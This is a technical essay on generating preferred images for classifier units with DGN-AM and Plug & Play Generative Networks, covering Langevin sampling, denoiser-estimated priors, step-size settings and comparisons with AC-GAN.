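DGN-AM's most serious failure is that it repeatedly produces nearly the same image. For the "cardoon" unit (a thistle-like plant with purple flowers), different random starting codes lead to images with two or three flowers seen from slightly different angles, and nearly all are close-ups of a single plant against a green background. Photographs picked at random from the cardoon class vary much more.

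The synthetic images resemble the nine photographs that activate the unit most. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues showed nine synthetic images for each unit next to its top nine validation photographs. In 2017, the PPGN group repeated the comparison with training photographs and found the same pattern for other classes, such as "fire engine". They call this pattern convergence to the "top-9 mode".

The search does not use the top nine photographs, yet it arrives at the same kind of image, so in this respect the method seems to work as intended. G was trained on ImageNet, including the cardoon class, but it also learned to draw many other kinds of cardoon picture that the search did not pick. The comparison is again by eye, with no measurement of how similar the two sets are.

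But Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that the top nine photographs may show only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit. If DGN-AM's results look like those photographs, they have the same limitation. Someone with the dataset could learn about as much about variety from a quick search through the photographs. Without the dataset, someone may conclude that a unit responds only to close-ups of cardoons, when it also responds, somewhat less strongly, to a whole field of them.

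The searches produce similar images partly because the update contains no random term, so the starting code is the only source of variety, and every search climbs the same function. In the toy example above, all starting codes within the limits end at (3, 0). CaffeNet and G together form a far more complicated function that may have many peaks, but the searches still tend to reach the same kind of image. The penalty does not help, because it pulls all codes towards the same point.

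### Activating two units at once

One way to get a different image for a unit is to optimize for a second object in the same image. Maximizing the sum of the two units' activations usually fails, because the search mostly increases one of them. If the "bell pepper" unit is easier to activate than the "candle" unit, the search raises the sum fastest by adding peppers to the image, and no candle appears.

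Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two activations:

h* = argmax [ a₁ + a₂ − λ‖h‖ − γ|a₁ − a₂| ]

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two units for the image G(h), and γ sets how strongly the search balances them. While a₁ is ahead, the gradient of the three activation terms is

(1 − γ) ∂a₁/∂h + (1 + γ) ∂a₂/∂h

so the weaker unit gets more weight. With γ = 0.5, for example, it counts three times as much as the stronger one. With γ = 1 the search works only on the weaker unit until it catches up, and with a larger γ it actively lowers the stronger one.

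The results depended on the pair. Many of the combinations involved "brambling", a small orange and black bird:

- With "goldfish", the search painted the bird red.
- With "gazelle", it gave the bird horns.
- With "dining table", it put the bird on a table.
- With "apron", it printed the bird on the cloth.

Other pairs produced scenes that neither unit had produced alone. "American lobster" and "candles" produced people eating a lobster from a plate, and "prison" and "candles" produced a prison seen from outside at night. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues show a castle that seems to be burning, produced from "castle" and "candles", and a candle standing on a piano, produced from "piano" and "candles". Both images strongly activate the "candles" unit.

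These pictures show that a unit can respond strongly to images quite unlike its usual preferred stimulus. Optimizing for one unit alone did not find such images. The pictures are harder to interpret, though. The people at the table may be there because the "lobster" unit responds to diners, because candles and dinners appear together in the photographs that trained both networks, or because G could not combine a lobster with candlelight in a better way. One could test these explanations by removing the people from the image and measuring both activations again.

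The survey also suggests raising one unit's activation while lowering another's, so that the image shows how the network tells apart two similar animals, such as the impala and the hartebeest.

Pairing units is a limited source of variety because someone has to choose the partner unit, and each partner adds its own content to the image. Thirty images of bramblings with thirty other objects do not show how bramblings themselves vary. PPGN is instead designed to produce varied images for a single unit.

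## Sampling varied images with a learned prior and noise

PPGN replaces the search for one best code with a random walk that is meant to visit many good ones. Each step moves the code towards typical codes, moves it towards the chosen class and adds random noise. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* derives these three terms from a probability distribution over images of a class. The derivation is sound, but the version that produced the best images adds so little noise that it is closer to optimization than to sampling.

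### Deriving the update

Let p(x, y) be the probability density of drawing an image x together with a label y. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor is the image prior, and the second is the class probability, which a classifier estimates. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* treats them as two experts, one for whether the image looks natural and one for whether it belongs to the class. A fooling image satisfies only the second, so the product of the two factors should be tiny.

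The label stays fixed at the chosen class c during a run. In principle the label could change as well, but a small step rarely leads from one class to another, because images halfway between two classes have almost no probability. With the label fixed, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y = c) = p(x) p(y = c | x) / p(y = c)

Taking logs turns the product into a sum. The denominator does not depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient:

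∂log p(x | y = c)/∂x = ∂log p(x)/∂x + ∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x

The score is the gradient of a log density with respect to the input. The score for images of one class is therefore the score of all images plus the log-softmax gradient, which backpropagation already computes.

The same argument works for codes. Since G maps each code to exactly one image, the image drops out of the formula and leaves p(h, y) = p(h) p(y|h), where p(y|h) is the classifier's output for G(h). The PPGN update is

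hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ ∂log p(hₜ)/∂hₜ + ε₂ ∂log p(y = c | hₜ)/∂hₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

- The ε₁ term is the prior step. It moves the code towards codes that photographs of any class would produce.
- The ε₂ term is the class step. It moves the code towards images that the classifier assigns to class c with more confidence.
- The last term is noise, a fresh Gaussian draw with standard deviation ε₃ for each of the 4,096 entries.

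### Why a sampler needs noise

Without the noise, the update climbs towards a peak of p(h | y = c), which can be unlike typical samples from the distribution. Suppose that the 4,096 entries of a code were independent, each with mean zero and variance 9. Gradient ascent would return the most probable code, which is all zeros, but nearly every code drawn from this distribution would have a length close to 3 × √4096 = 192.

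Drawing a sample means landing in each region as often as its probability warrants. When nobody knows how to do this directly, the usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sequence of random steps whose long-run visits follow the desired distribution. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, each round works like this:

1. Propose a new point by adding Gaussian noise to the current one.
2. Compute the ratio of the density at the new point to the density at the old one.
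3. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put the rest of the time.

If a proposed point is half as probable as the current one, the chain thus accepts it half the time. The rule is correct for any density one can compute, but the steps wander without direction, so the chain mixes slowly, meaning it takes a long time to get from one kind of image to another.

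The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm adds a direction. It proposes

x′ = x + (σ²/2) ∂log p(x)/∂x + N(0, σ²)

and then accepts or rejects x′, using a ratio that also corrects for uphill proposals being likelier than downhill ones. A single number, σ, sets both the gradient step and the noise. (One table in the PPGN supplement prints the gradient step as σ/2, but the derivation has σ²/2, which is the right value.) As σ shrinks, the acceptance probability approaches 1.

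PPGN instead accepts every proposal and lets the user set the gradient steps and the noise separately. Nguyen and colleagues call the result MALA-approx. They took the idea of skipping the rejection step from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. That method also shrinks its steps over time.

### The cost of each shortcut

A one-dimensional example shows how much each change can matter. The calculation is not from the PPGN paper. Let the target be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 9, whose score at h is −h/9. With σ² = 2, the gradient step is 1 and the proposal is

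h′ = h − h/9 + N(0, 2)

If the chain accepts every proposal, its long-run variance v must satisfy v = (8/9)²v + 2, which gives v = 9.53. The samples spread slightly too widely because the chain never rejects steps that go too far out. Smaller steps reduce this error, and σ² = 0.2 gives a variance of 9.05. Omitting the rejection step makes little difference in this easy case, but large steps would cause more error with a real distribution that has narrow ridges.

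Setting the noise independently of the gradient step distorts the distribution of samples more. If the gradient step stays at 1 but the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1.41 to 0.1, the long-run variance drops from 9.53 to 0.048. Samples that should spread over several units in each direction then cluster within a few tenths of a unit of the peak.

For small steps there is a general formula. With separate settings, the chain samples from a density proportional to

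p(h)ᵃ p(y = c | h)ᵇ, where a = 2ε₁/ε₃² and b = 2ε₂/ε₃²

Proper Langevin sampling has ε₁ = ε₂ = ε₃²/2, so both exponents are 1. Raising both by the same factor sharpens the whole distribution around its peaks. Raising only b increases the classifier's influence relative to the prior.

Nguyen and colleagues say they dropped the rejection step because it requires p itself, and their method supplies only the gradient. However, adding up the score along a path between two codes gives the difference in their log densities, which is enough to compute the acceptance ratio. Alain and Bengio (2012) built an approximate rejection step this way in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. They tested it on artificial data from a one-dimensional curve in a ten-dimensional space, and the samples closely resembled the original points. PPGN could have done the same for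 p(h), but it would have had to evaluate the score several times per step.

### A denoiser supplies the score

The class step needs only backpropagation through G and the classifier, but the prior step also needs the score, ∂log p(h)/∂h. Because p(h) has no known formula for fc6 codes, PPGN estimates the score with a denoising autoencoder.

R denotes the whole autoencoder, encoder followed by decoder. Training adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a clean code h, producing a noisy code h̃, and adjusts R to minimize ‖R(h̃) − h‖². Many clean codes could have produced the same h̃, so the best single guess is their average, weighted by each code's probability given h̃, just as averaging minimizes G's pixel error. If clean codes are more common on one side of h̃, the average lies on that side, so the vector from h̃ to R(h̃) points towards higher density.

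The length of the arrow is informative too. Let q be the density of noisy codes, which is p blurred by the noise:

q(h̃) = ∫ p(h) N(h̃; h, σ²) dh

Here N(h̃; h, σ²) is the Gaussian density at h̃ with mean h. Its derivative with respect to h̃ is itself multiplied by (h − h̃)/σ². Differentiating under the integral and dividing by q(h̃) therefore gives

∂log q(h̃)/∂h̃ = (average clean code given h̃ − h̃)/σ² = (R(h̃) − h̃)/σ²

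for the best possible R. The denoiser's correction, divided by the noise variance, is exactly the score of the blurred density. As σ goes to zero the blur disappears, and the same expression approaches the score of p.

*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) traces the idea to work by Vincent in 2011, which connected certain denoising autoencoders to score estimation. Alain and Bengio extended it to autoencoders of any form, provided they have enough capacity and data and the noise is small. Their result also showed that an autoencoder's reconstruction error measures the steepness of the log density, rather than how improbable an input is, as previously thought. The steepness is zero at local minima of the density as well as at local maxima.

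They illustrated this with 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. The arrows R(x) − x pointed toward the nearest arm of the spiral and shrank to zero on the arm itself. The arrows also shrank to zero halfway between two arms, even though there was no data there.

PPGN substitutes the estimate into its update and absorbs the division by σ² into ε₁:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ (R(hₜ) − hₜ) + ε₂ ∂log p(y = c | hₜ)/∂hₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

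The prior step would replace the code with its denoised version if ε₁ were 1. With ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, it moves the code a hundred-thousandth of the way there.

### A worked case with Gaussian codes

Take a code with one entry, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 9, and add noise of variance 1. Noisy codes then have variance 10. Nine tenths of that variance comes from the code itself, so the best guess for the clean value is

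R(h) = 0.9h

At h = 6, the denoiser returns 5.4, so the estimated score is (5.4 − 6)/1 = −0.60. This equals the score of the noisy distribution at 6, which is −6/10, but is 10% weaker than the true score of the clean distribution, −6/9 ≈ −0.67.

For other noise levels, the estimate at h is −h/(9 + σ²):

| Noise variance σ² | R(6) | Estimated score at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.993 | −0.666 |
| 1 | 5.4 | −0.600 |
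| 9 | 3 | −0.333 |

The table, in which small noise looks better, assumes a perfect denoiser. A real denoiser learns from examples, and when the noise is small, these all lie close to the data. Alain and Bengio found that such a denoiser can behave strangely away from the data. In one of their poorly trained autoencoders, some arrows led to regions with no data, and a sampler that reached those regions could not get back. With too much noise, the model blurs the details. This trade-off matters for PPGN because a search from a random code may begin far from any code that a photograph would produce.

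The score is the gradient of a function, so following it always leads uphill on that function. The vectors R(h) − h from a trained autoencoder are not guaranteed to have this property. They may closely resemble a gradient but still circulate slightly, in which case they are not the score of any density. Alain and Bengio note this problem but did not find it harmful in practice, and they got better results without a constraint that would have removed it.

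### Earlier methods as settings of ε

The PPGN framework describes older kinds of activation maximization as choices of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃), whether the search changes pixels or codes.

Searching with no prior corresponds to the setting (0, 1, 0). This is equivalent to using a prior under which all images are equally probable, since the score of a uniform density is zero everywhere. From this point of view, fooling images are a reasonable result of a badly posed problem, because the prior does not favor photographs over other arrays of pixels.

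Norm decay, including DGN-AM as stated in 2017, corresponds to the setting (λ, 1, 0) with a Gaussian prior centred at zero. This prior is crude because it treats every direction from zero alike, whereas real fc6 codes are never negative and their entries depend on one another.

Blur and jitter fit less neatly, because some operations of this kind correspond to no density that anyone can write down.

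None of these methods adds noise. Under this framework, DGN-AM lacks both a learned prior and a noise term. The PPGN experiments give much stronger evidence that the prior matters than that the noise does.

### How much noise PPGN adds

The comparison in this part is not in the PPGN paper, but it uses only the paper's formulas and settings. A Langevin step that multiplies the score by ε needs noise with standard deviation √(2ε), as *Langevin Dynamics*, an online tutorial, also writes it. For ε = 1 that is 1.41. The table applies the rule to the class step of each PPGN variant with a learned prior:

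| Variant | ε₂ | Noise that ε₂ requires | Noise used, ε₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x, which searches pixels | 10⁵ | 447 | 25.6 |
| PPGN-h, with a separate autoencoder for codes | 1 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Joint PPGN-h, with G trained on noisy codes | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, the preferred variant | 1 | 1.41 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The class step in the preferred variant requires about 10¹⁷ times as much noise as the sampler adds. The prior step is only 10⁻⁵, but if it multiplied a true score, it would still require noise of 0.0045, hundreds of trillions of times what the sampler adds.

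Noise of 10⁻¹⁷ is also too small to change most entries of the code in computer arithmetic. The mean fc6 activation is about 10. Near 10, neighbouring numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart in the common 32-bit format and about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart in the 64-bit format, so adding 10⁻¹⁷ to 10 gives 10 in both. An entry at or very near zero can store the change, but rounding will usually remove it when G's first layer adds that entry to thousands of others.

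As printed, the preferred procedure is close to deterministic gradient ascent with a slight pull from a learned prior. The earlier formula implies the same, because its exponent b would be 2 × 10³⁴, and a density raised to such a power is practically zero except at its highest peak.

Joint PPGN-h is the only variant whose noise comes close to suiting its class step, but its settings give the prior almost no weight if R(h) − h is treated as the score. In that case, ε₁ = 10⁻⁵ and ε₃ = 1 give exponents of a = 0.00002 for the prior and b = 2 for the class. (This leaves out the noise that Joint PPGN-h also adds to the image and the pool5 features.) If one code is a million times as probable as another under p(h), an exponent of 0.00002 reduces that ratio to 1.0003.

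Restoring the rejection step would not make the preferred variant a correct sampler either, because the step would reject practically every move. The chance of accepting a move depends on how likely the chain would be to make the reverse move. In the Gaussian example, a gradient step of 1 takes the code from 6 to 5.33, and the next one would take it to 4.74. To get back from 5.33 to 6, the noise would have to add 1.26, which is more than 10¹⁷ standard deviations.

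The preferred variant's prior is also further from the theory than it appears from its formula. Its R passes the code through G to make an image and then through E to get a code back. Nobody trained this pair to remove noise from codes, so there is no σ² to divide by, and the proof does not cover it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the pair is not formally a denoising autoencoder. They did find that G tolerates noise in the code of up to about 20% of the mean activation, so R(h) − h may still point towards codes that yield realistic images, although it has not been established as a score.

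### The case for separate step sizes

Nguyen and colleagues defend the decoupling partly by arguing that stochastic gradient descent already introduces randomness, which breaks the exact link between step size and added noise. They add that this randomness is not perfectly Gaussian, so manual control may also correct some of the bias. The argument suits the method they borrowed from, where each gradient comes from a random subset of the training data. It is harder to apply to PPGN, because its networks are frozen during sampling and its printed update draws no random subset, so the gradient at a given code is always the same.

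They also point out that changing the ratio of gradient to noise amounts to changing the temperature. In physics, a system visits states with probability proportional to exp(−V/T), where V is the energy and T the temperature. The matching noise is √(2Tε), as in Extropic's software tutorial *Sampling Langevin dynamics on a graph Ising model*. Less noise means a colder system, which stays nearer its low-energy states, here the most probable codes. They are correct, and sampling at a somewhat reduced temperature is a reasonable way to trade variety for quality. But with ε = 1 and noise of 10⁻¹⁷, T is 5 × 10⁻³⁵, which is so low that the sampler is an optimizer. A change of temperature also does not account for the 100,000-fold gap between ε₁ and ε₂, which alters the balance between prior and class.

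The best argument for separate settings is that they gave a better compromise between quality and variety in practice. "Plug & Play Generative Networks" suggests that they may make up for the missing rejection step. For someone who wants to see what a unit responds to, varied and legible pictures may matter more than a correct sampler. However, how often something appears in the samples does not measure its probability under the model. If 30 of 100 PPGN images of volcanoes show an eruption, it does not follow that the model gives eruptions a probability of 30%.

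It remains puzzling why the images vary. When Nguyen and colleagues ran DGN-AM without the prior step (ε₁ = 0) but with the same noise of 10⁻¹⁷, the chain kept producing one kind of image. Adding the prior step made the images vary, so the noise cannot explain the difference. Yet the prior steps are tiny. At 10⁻⁵ each, they add up to about 0.2% of the distance from a code to its reconstruction over a typical run of 200 steps. A summary of *Plug & Play Generative Networks* on co-author Jason Yosinski's website describes the fast mixing as "a bit weird and surprising".

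Several explanations are possible. The log-softmax gradient shrinks as the class probability approaches 1, which lets the weak prior term dominate until the image drifts and the probability falls. Steps of constant size may overshoot the peaks, so that a tiny perturbation leads to a different path. Following the vectors R(h) − h may lead in circles instead of to a resting point. Or the code may rescale the steps in a way that the published rule omits. The paper does not test these explanations against each other.

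### Denoisers at many noise levels

Later image generators kept PPGN's sum of two gradients and changed how they obtain the prior. In 2019, Song and Ermon trained one network to estimate scores at a range of noise levels. Diffusion models, which also generate images by repeated denoising, do much the same. Sampling starts at a high noise level, where the blurred density covers the space between different kinds of image, and moves down to levels that preserve detail. This avoids choosing a single σ, which would either lose detail or fail to cover that space.

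A single noise level is enough in theory but difficult in practice. *Journey to the BAOAB-Limit* reports that plain Langevin sampling at one level produces poor images. More elaborate update rules did well at a single level and produced varied images within one long chain, so the poor images are partly due to the simple update rule.

Dhariwal and Nichol added the class step to diffusion models in 2021 and called it classifier guidance. At each denoising step, they multiplied the gradient of log p(y|x) by a user-chosen factor and added the result to the score. Factors above 1 gave clearer images of the class but less variety, much like raising ε₂ relative to ε₁. They had to train their classifier on noisy images because it receives images that are only partly denoised. PPGN's classifier receives only images produced by G, so an ordinary classifier trained on clean photographs works.

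## Choosing a plug-and-play variant and setting its step sizes

Generating varied images for a unit requires choosing a learned prior and three multipliers: ε₁ for the prior step, ε₂ for the class step and ε₃ for the noise. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues tested four learned priors and reran DGN-AM for comparison. Noiseless Joint PPGN-h gave the best images, and Evolving AI Lab released that variant's generator, so it is the natural place to start. The other variants are mainly useful for showing which parts of the method matter.

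### The five treatments

| Treatment | Prior | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Denoiser for pixels | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) | Images blur over time and change only slightly in hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM, 2017 rerun | No learned prior | (0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Better images, but nearly the same one throughout a chain |
| PPGN-h | Separate denoiser for fc6 codes | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Little gain over DGN-AM |
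| Joint PPGN-h | G and E together, trained with noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, 1), plus noise on pixels and pool5 features | Fastest mixing |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | G and E together, trained without noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Best images, slightly slower mixing than Joint PPGN-h |

Nguyen and colleagues judged these outcomes by eye. The published comparison shows chains for two classes, "planetarium" and "kite" (the bird), started once from the code of a real image and once from a random code. The ranking was the same from both starting points, but the comparison covers only two of the thousand classes.

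PPGN-x searches over pixels using a shallow denoiser, which encodes an image only as far as AlexNet's conv1 and decodes it with three upconvolutional layers. Units in conv1 take input from tiny patches, so this denoiser can learn about local texture but very little about whether a picture contains a whole object. It also trained for only 25,000 updates, compared with a million for G. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* also tests a stronger pixel prior, Joint PPGN-x, which passes the image through E and then G. According to the paper's supplementary materials, Joint PPGN-x did better than PPGN-x and worse than Joint PPGN-h, but the materials do not include its images.

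PPGN-h moves the search to fc6 codes and adds a separate denoiser, whose seven fully connected layers narrow from 4,096 units to 500 and then widen again. Larger denoisers worked no better. The chains mixed faster than those of PPGN-x, but the samples resembled DGN-AM's and still lacked quality and variety. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the denoiser modelled the distribution of codes poorly. The noise may also have hurt the samples, because in a later test with Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, noise of 10⁻⁵ gave worse images than noise of 10⁻¹⁷.

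Joint PPGN-h uses G and E themselves as the denoiser. While training G, the group added Gaussian noise to the pixels, the pool5 features and the code, with standard deviations of 1, 4 and 1, or about 1% of the mean pixel value and 10% of the mean activation in each of the two layers. They also added the fc6 reconstruction loss described earlier. They hoped that a generator trained this way would tolerate more noise during sampling, which might speed up mixing. Adding more noise during training made the training unstable.

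Anyone who reimplements Joint PPGN-h should check whether the sampling noise stays in the code. If each step adds noise of standard deviation 1 and nothing removes it, an entry drifts by about √200 ≈ 14 over 200 steps, more than the mean fc6 activation of about 10. The prior step, at 10⁻⁵, is far too weak to reverse this drift. Adding the noise to a temporary copy of the code, which is passed through the networks and then discarded, would avoid the build-up. The printed update rule keeps the noise in the code, and the paper does not discuss why this doesn't ruin the images.

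The cleanest comparison in the table is between the DGN-AM rerun, where ε₁ is 0, and Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, where ε₁ is 10⁻⁵, because nothing else differs between them.

### Why G followed by E can act as a prior

In both joint variants, the denoiser is R(h) = E(G(h)), so the prior step follows E(G(h)) − h.

The order matters because the paper writes the pair as G(E(·)), which normally means applying E first and would map an image to an image. The comments in the released code, which CreateAMind (2018) reproduced in *最强生成模型PPGN代码开放*, give E(G(h)) − h and describe the pair as an "upside down" autoencoder.

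Suppose that two features always occur with equal strength in photographs, and that G can generate only images in which they do. If the search reaches the code (6, 2), G generates a similar image with equal features, which E encodes as (4, 4). The prior step then points along (−2, 2), which lowers the first entry and raises the second. At (4, 4), the correction is zero. Norm decay would instead pull (6, 2) along (−6, −2), shrinking both entries but keeping their ratio at 3 to 1.

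The group models the code by way of an image because a separate denoiser for codes has to learn from scratch which combinations of 4,096 numbers are plausible. G has already learned to generate realistic images, and E measures which features those images contain.

However, E(G(h)) − h can be substantial even when h comes from a photograph, given the 48% feature error of Dosovitskiy and Brox's fc6 reconstructions. Part of the prior step therefore reflects what G fails to reproduce.

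### Resistance to noise in the code

Nguyen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the codes of real photographs and looked at the images that G produced. The noise had a standard deviation of 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the mean fc6 activation. Image quality stayed good up to about 20%, although this generator was trained without noise or a penalty for instability.

This helps the pair to act as a denoiser. Let n be the noise in a code. If G draws nearly the same image from h + n as from h, then E returns nearly the same code, and the correction is

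E(G(h + n)) − (h + n) ≈ [E(G(h)) − h] − n

The final term removes exactly the noise that was added, and the bracket is the reconstruction error that would exist without that noise. A generator that produced the same image from every code would also pass this stability test, so the pair must be insensitive to small disturbances and still produce different images from the codes of different photographs.

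The paper offers three possible reasons for the stability:

- G and E did not train jointly. Two networks that train together can settle on a fragile private code, in which small changes carry information. E was fixed before G's training began.
- The fc6 features describe the overall content of an image. A small error in many of them need not change what the picture shows, whereas an error in a low-level feature alters a particular patch.
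- The adversarial loss pushes G's output towards realistic images. Several slightly different codes may therefore lead to much the same picture.

Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the explanation is separate training, and the fragile private code is only one way it could work. They did not test any of the three. One could test the role of the adversarial loss by repeating the noise experiment with the generator trained without it.

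The experiment tests G somewhat harder than the percentages suggest, because codes are never negative and the noise makes about half of the zero entries negative, so G had to handle a kind of input it had never received. But the experiment covers only random noise around the codes of photographs. A search moves the code consistently in the direction that most raises a class probability, and G's stability under random noise does not guarantee that it is stable under such changes.

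### What happens when ε₁ and ε₃ change

The group varied ε₁ in Noiseless Joint PPGN-h while holding ε₂ at 1 and ε₃ at 10⁻¹⁷. The sampling chain started from the code of a real image, with "planetarium" as the target class. With ε₁ = 0, the chain did not mix at all. As ε₁ rose from 10⁻¹¹ through 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, the chain moved faster between different planetariums. At 10⁻¹, the prior outweighed the class step, and the chain drifted from one generic image to another. The group chose 10⁻⁵ because it gave the best combination of quality and variety for many classes.

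Evolving AI Lab describes the values similarly in the code's instructions. The default is 10⁻⁵, a value of 10⁻³ gives a "more abstract style", and 10⁻¹ amounts to "ignoring class gradient".

It is surprising that a step size of 10⁻¹¹ has any effect, since 200 such steps cover only two billionths of the distance from a code to its reconstruction. The prior is therefore less likely to work simply by pulling codes towards plausible ones. The sweep is still a useful guide to the released software, whatever the mechanism.

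The group tried noise settings of ε₃ = 10⁻¹, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁷, again with "planetarium". More noise often made the images worse and did not reliably speed up mixing.

This seems at odds with G's tolerance for noise of about 2 per entry (20% of the mean activation), but noise can accumulate over a chain. At ε₃ = 0.1, an entry would wander by about 1.4 in 200 steps and 2 in 400, which may explain the poor images at that setting. Accumulation cannot explain a difference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁷, since noise of 10⁻⁵ adds up to only 0.00014 over 200 steps. Because only one class is shown, some of the differences between the smaller settings may be due to chance.

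Both sweeps change one multiplier at a time, and neither changes ε₂. They therefore do not show whether a stronger prior would work well with a stronger class step, or whether more noise would help if ε₁ were large enough to remove it.

### Misprints in the published settings

Three slips in the supplementary materials could mislead someone who copies settings from them:

- The caption of the noise sweep gives (ε₁, ε₂) as (1, 10⁻⁵). The main text has (10⁻⁵, 1), which is almost certainly right. With the caption's values, the prior step would replace the code with its reconstruction every time, and the class would have almost no influence.
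- In the figure that compares the five treatments, the panel labels put Joint PPGN-h before Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, as the main text does. The long caption describes them in the opposite order. The findings agree once the descriptions are swapped: the version with noise mixes slightly faster and gives slightly worse images.
- The text on PPGN-x equates noise of 25.6 with 20% of the range of pixel values. For values from 0 to 255 it is 10%. The number 25.6 appears consistently, so it is the safer one to use.

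### From symptom to setting

The sweeps and the comparison of variants suggest the following adjustments, starting from (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷):

| Symptom | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| The chain keeps producing the same picture | Check that ε₁ is not zero, and raise it towards 10⁻⁵ if it is lower |
| The pictures look plausible but belong to other classes | Lower ε₁, especially if it is near 10⁻¹ |
| The pictures look abstract | Lower ε₁ from around 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
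| The pictures deteriorate as the chain runs | Lower ε₃, unless G trained with noise |
| The pictures turn blurry and barely change | Search codes instead of pixels |
| The pictures are good but change too slowly | Start more chains from random codes, or try Joint PPGN-h and accept slightly worse images |

For PPGN-h, Nguyen and colleagues also suggest scaling ε₁ and ε₃ up together for faster mixing or down together for more stable samples. They scaled both down to 10⁻⁵.

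These values are starting points for CaffeNet's classes. A different target network, or a unit in another layer, can have much larger or smaller gradients, so ε₂ = 1 would produce steps of a very different size. It makes sense to change one multiplier at a time, by factors of ten or a hundred, and to reuse the same few starting codes so that differences between runs come from the multiplier. Testing several classes helps avoid choosing values that work well only for one, such as planetariums.

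### Collecting the samples

To show the variety within a class, the group ran 10 chains of 200 steps each and kept the image from every step, for a total of 2,000 images. They discarded images that the classifier gave less than a 0.97 probability of belonging to the class, picked 400 of the rest at random, and arranged them with t-SNE, which places similar images near each other.

For "volcano", the results included dormant and erupting volcanoes, single and double peaks, forests and glaciers below, and skies from midday to night. For "pool table", they included green, blue and red felt, different lighting and different camera angles. The group then picked examples by hand to show the quality and range, so they are not a typical sample.

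Successive images in a chain resemble each other, so the 2,000 images are not independent, and a long chain can add many samples but little variety. If the filter removes about the same share from every chain, the final 400 contain around 40 images from each. The alternative is to start each chain from a new random code and keep only its last image, which takes 200 steps per image but needs no filtering or sorting. The group did this for five classes, such as "snail" and "tape player", and for one randomly chosen image from each of 120 random classes. They note that different multipliers for different chains could add more variety, but they kept the multipliers fixed for simplicity.

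The 0.97 filter also removes images that activate the unit moderately, which often show where one class begins to shade into another. In the 2014 fooling-image tests, the median confidence for correctly classified photographs was 86.7%, so more than half of them would fail this filter. The filter works for finding strong preferred stimuli, but someone who wants the unit's full range should also keep a random set of unfiltered images.

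The group also compared 60 random photographs of volcanoes with 60 random PPGN images and found that the generated images were high in quality but much less varied.

### Scores against AC-GAN and real photographs

AC-GAN, the auxiliary classifier GAN of Odena, Olah and Shlens, was the natural rival in 2016. It is an adversarially trained generator that takes a class label as input, and as far as the PPGN group knew, its 128 × 128 images were the largest that anyone had generated for ImageNet. The supplementary materials report these scores:

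| Images | Size | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Classes passing the diversity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, resized | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | – | – | 847 |

*Inception accuracy* is the share of images that Google's Inception network, a separate ImageNet classifier, assigns to the intended class. A generator could get a perfect score by repeating one clear image per class, and an image with the right texture but a garbled object may also be assigned to the intended class.

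PPGN has a built-in advantage on this measure because each image results from many steps that raise a classifier's confidence in the class. That classifier and Inception are different networks, but both learned from ImageNet's labels and probably rely on some of the same cues. AC-GAN also uses a classifier in training, but it generates each image in one pass. PPGN's advantage is even larger if its images in the table went through the 0.97 filter, which is unclear from the table's notes.

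The *Inception score* uses the same network but ignores the intended class. Let p(y|x) be Inception's probabilities for image x, and p(y) their average over all the images. The score is

exp( averageₓ Σᵧ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p(y)] )

The Inception score is high when the Inception network gives each image a high probability of belonging to one class and the images cover many classes. If Inception gave every image the same probabilities, the score would be 1. If it put all the probability on one class for every image and the images covered all 1,000 classes equally, the score would be 1,000. A single repeated image per class could also reach this maximum, so the score does not measure variety within a class. The score also rises with Inception's confidence, which the class step and the filter increase.

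*MS-SSIM*, or multi-scale structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images at several levels of detail. Identical images score 1. A lower average score across pairs of images from the same class means more variety. But the score depends on how pixels are arranged rather than what they depict, so two crops of the same dog can score as different, and images of random noise would appear very diverse.

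The *diversity test* counts the classes whose images are more varied, as measured by MS-SSIM, than the real photographs in ImageNet's least varied class. Real photographs score 999 because that class cannot be more varied than itself. The test is easy to pass, so PPGN can pass it for 829 classes even though its images have an average similarity of 0.23, more than twice the 0.10 of real photographs.

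PPGN's images are much more recognizable than AC-GAN's. Even after resizing, 54.8% of them get the intended label, over five times AC-GAN's share. The claim in the supplementary materials that the two methods produce similarly varied images is weaker, because it compares 829 classes for PPGN with 847 for AC-GAN using images of different sizes. At 128 × 128, PPGN passes the variety test in 770 classes, 77 fewer than AC-GAN. As of 2026, diffusion models and other later generators produce much better and more varied ImageNet images than PPGN.

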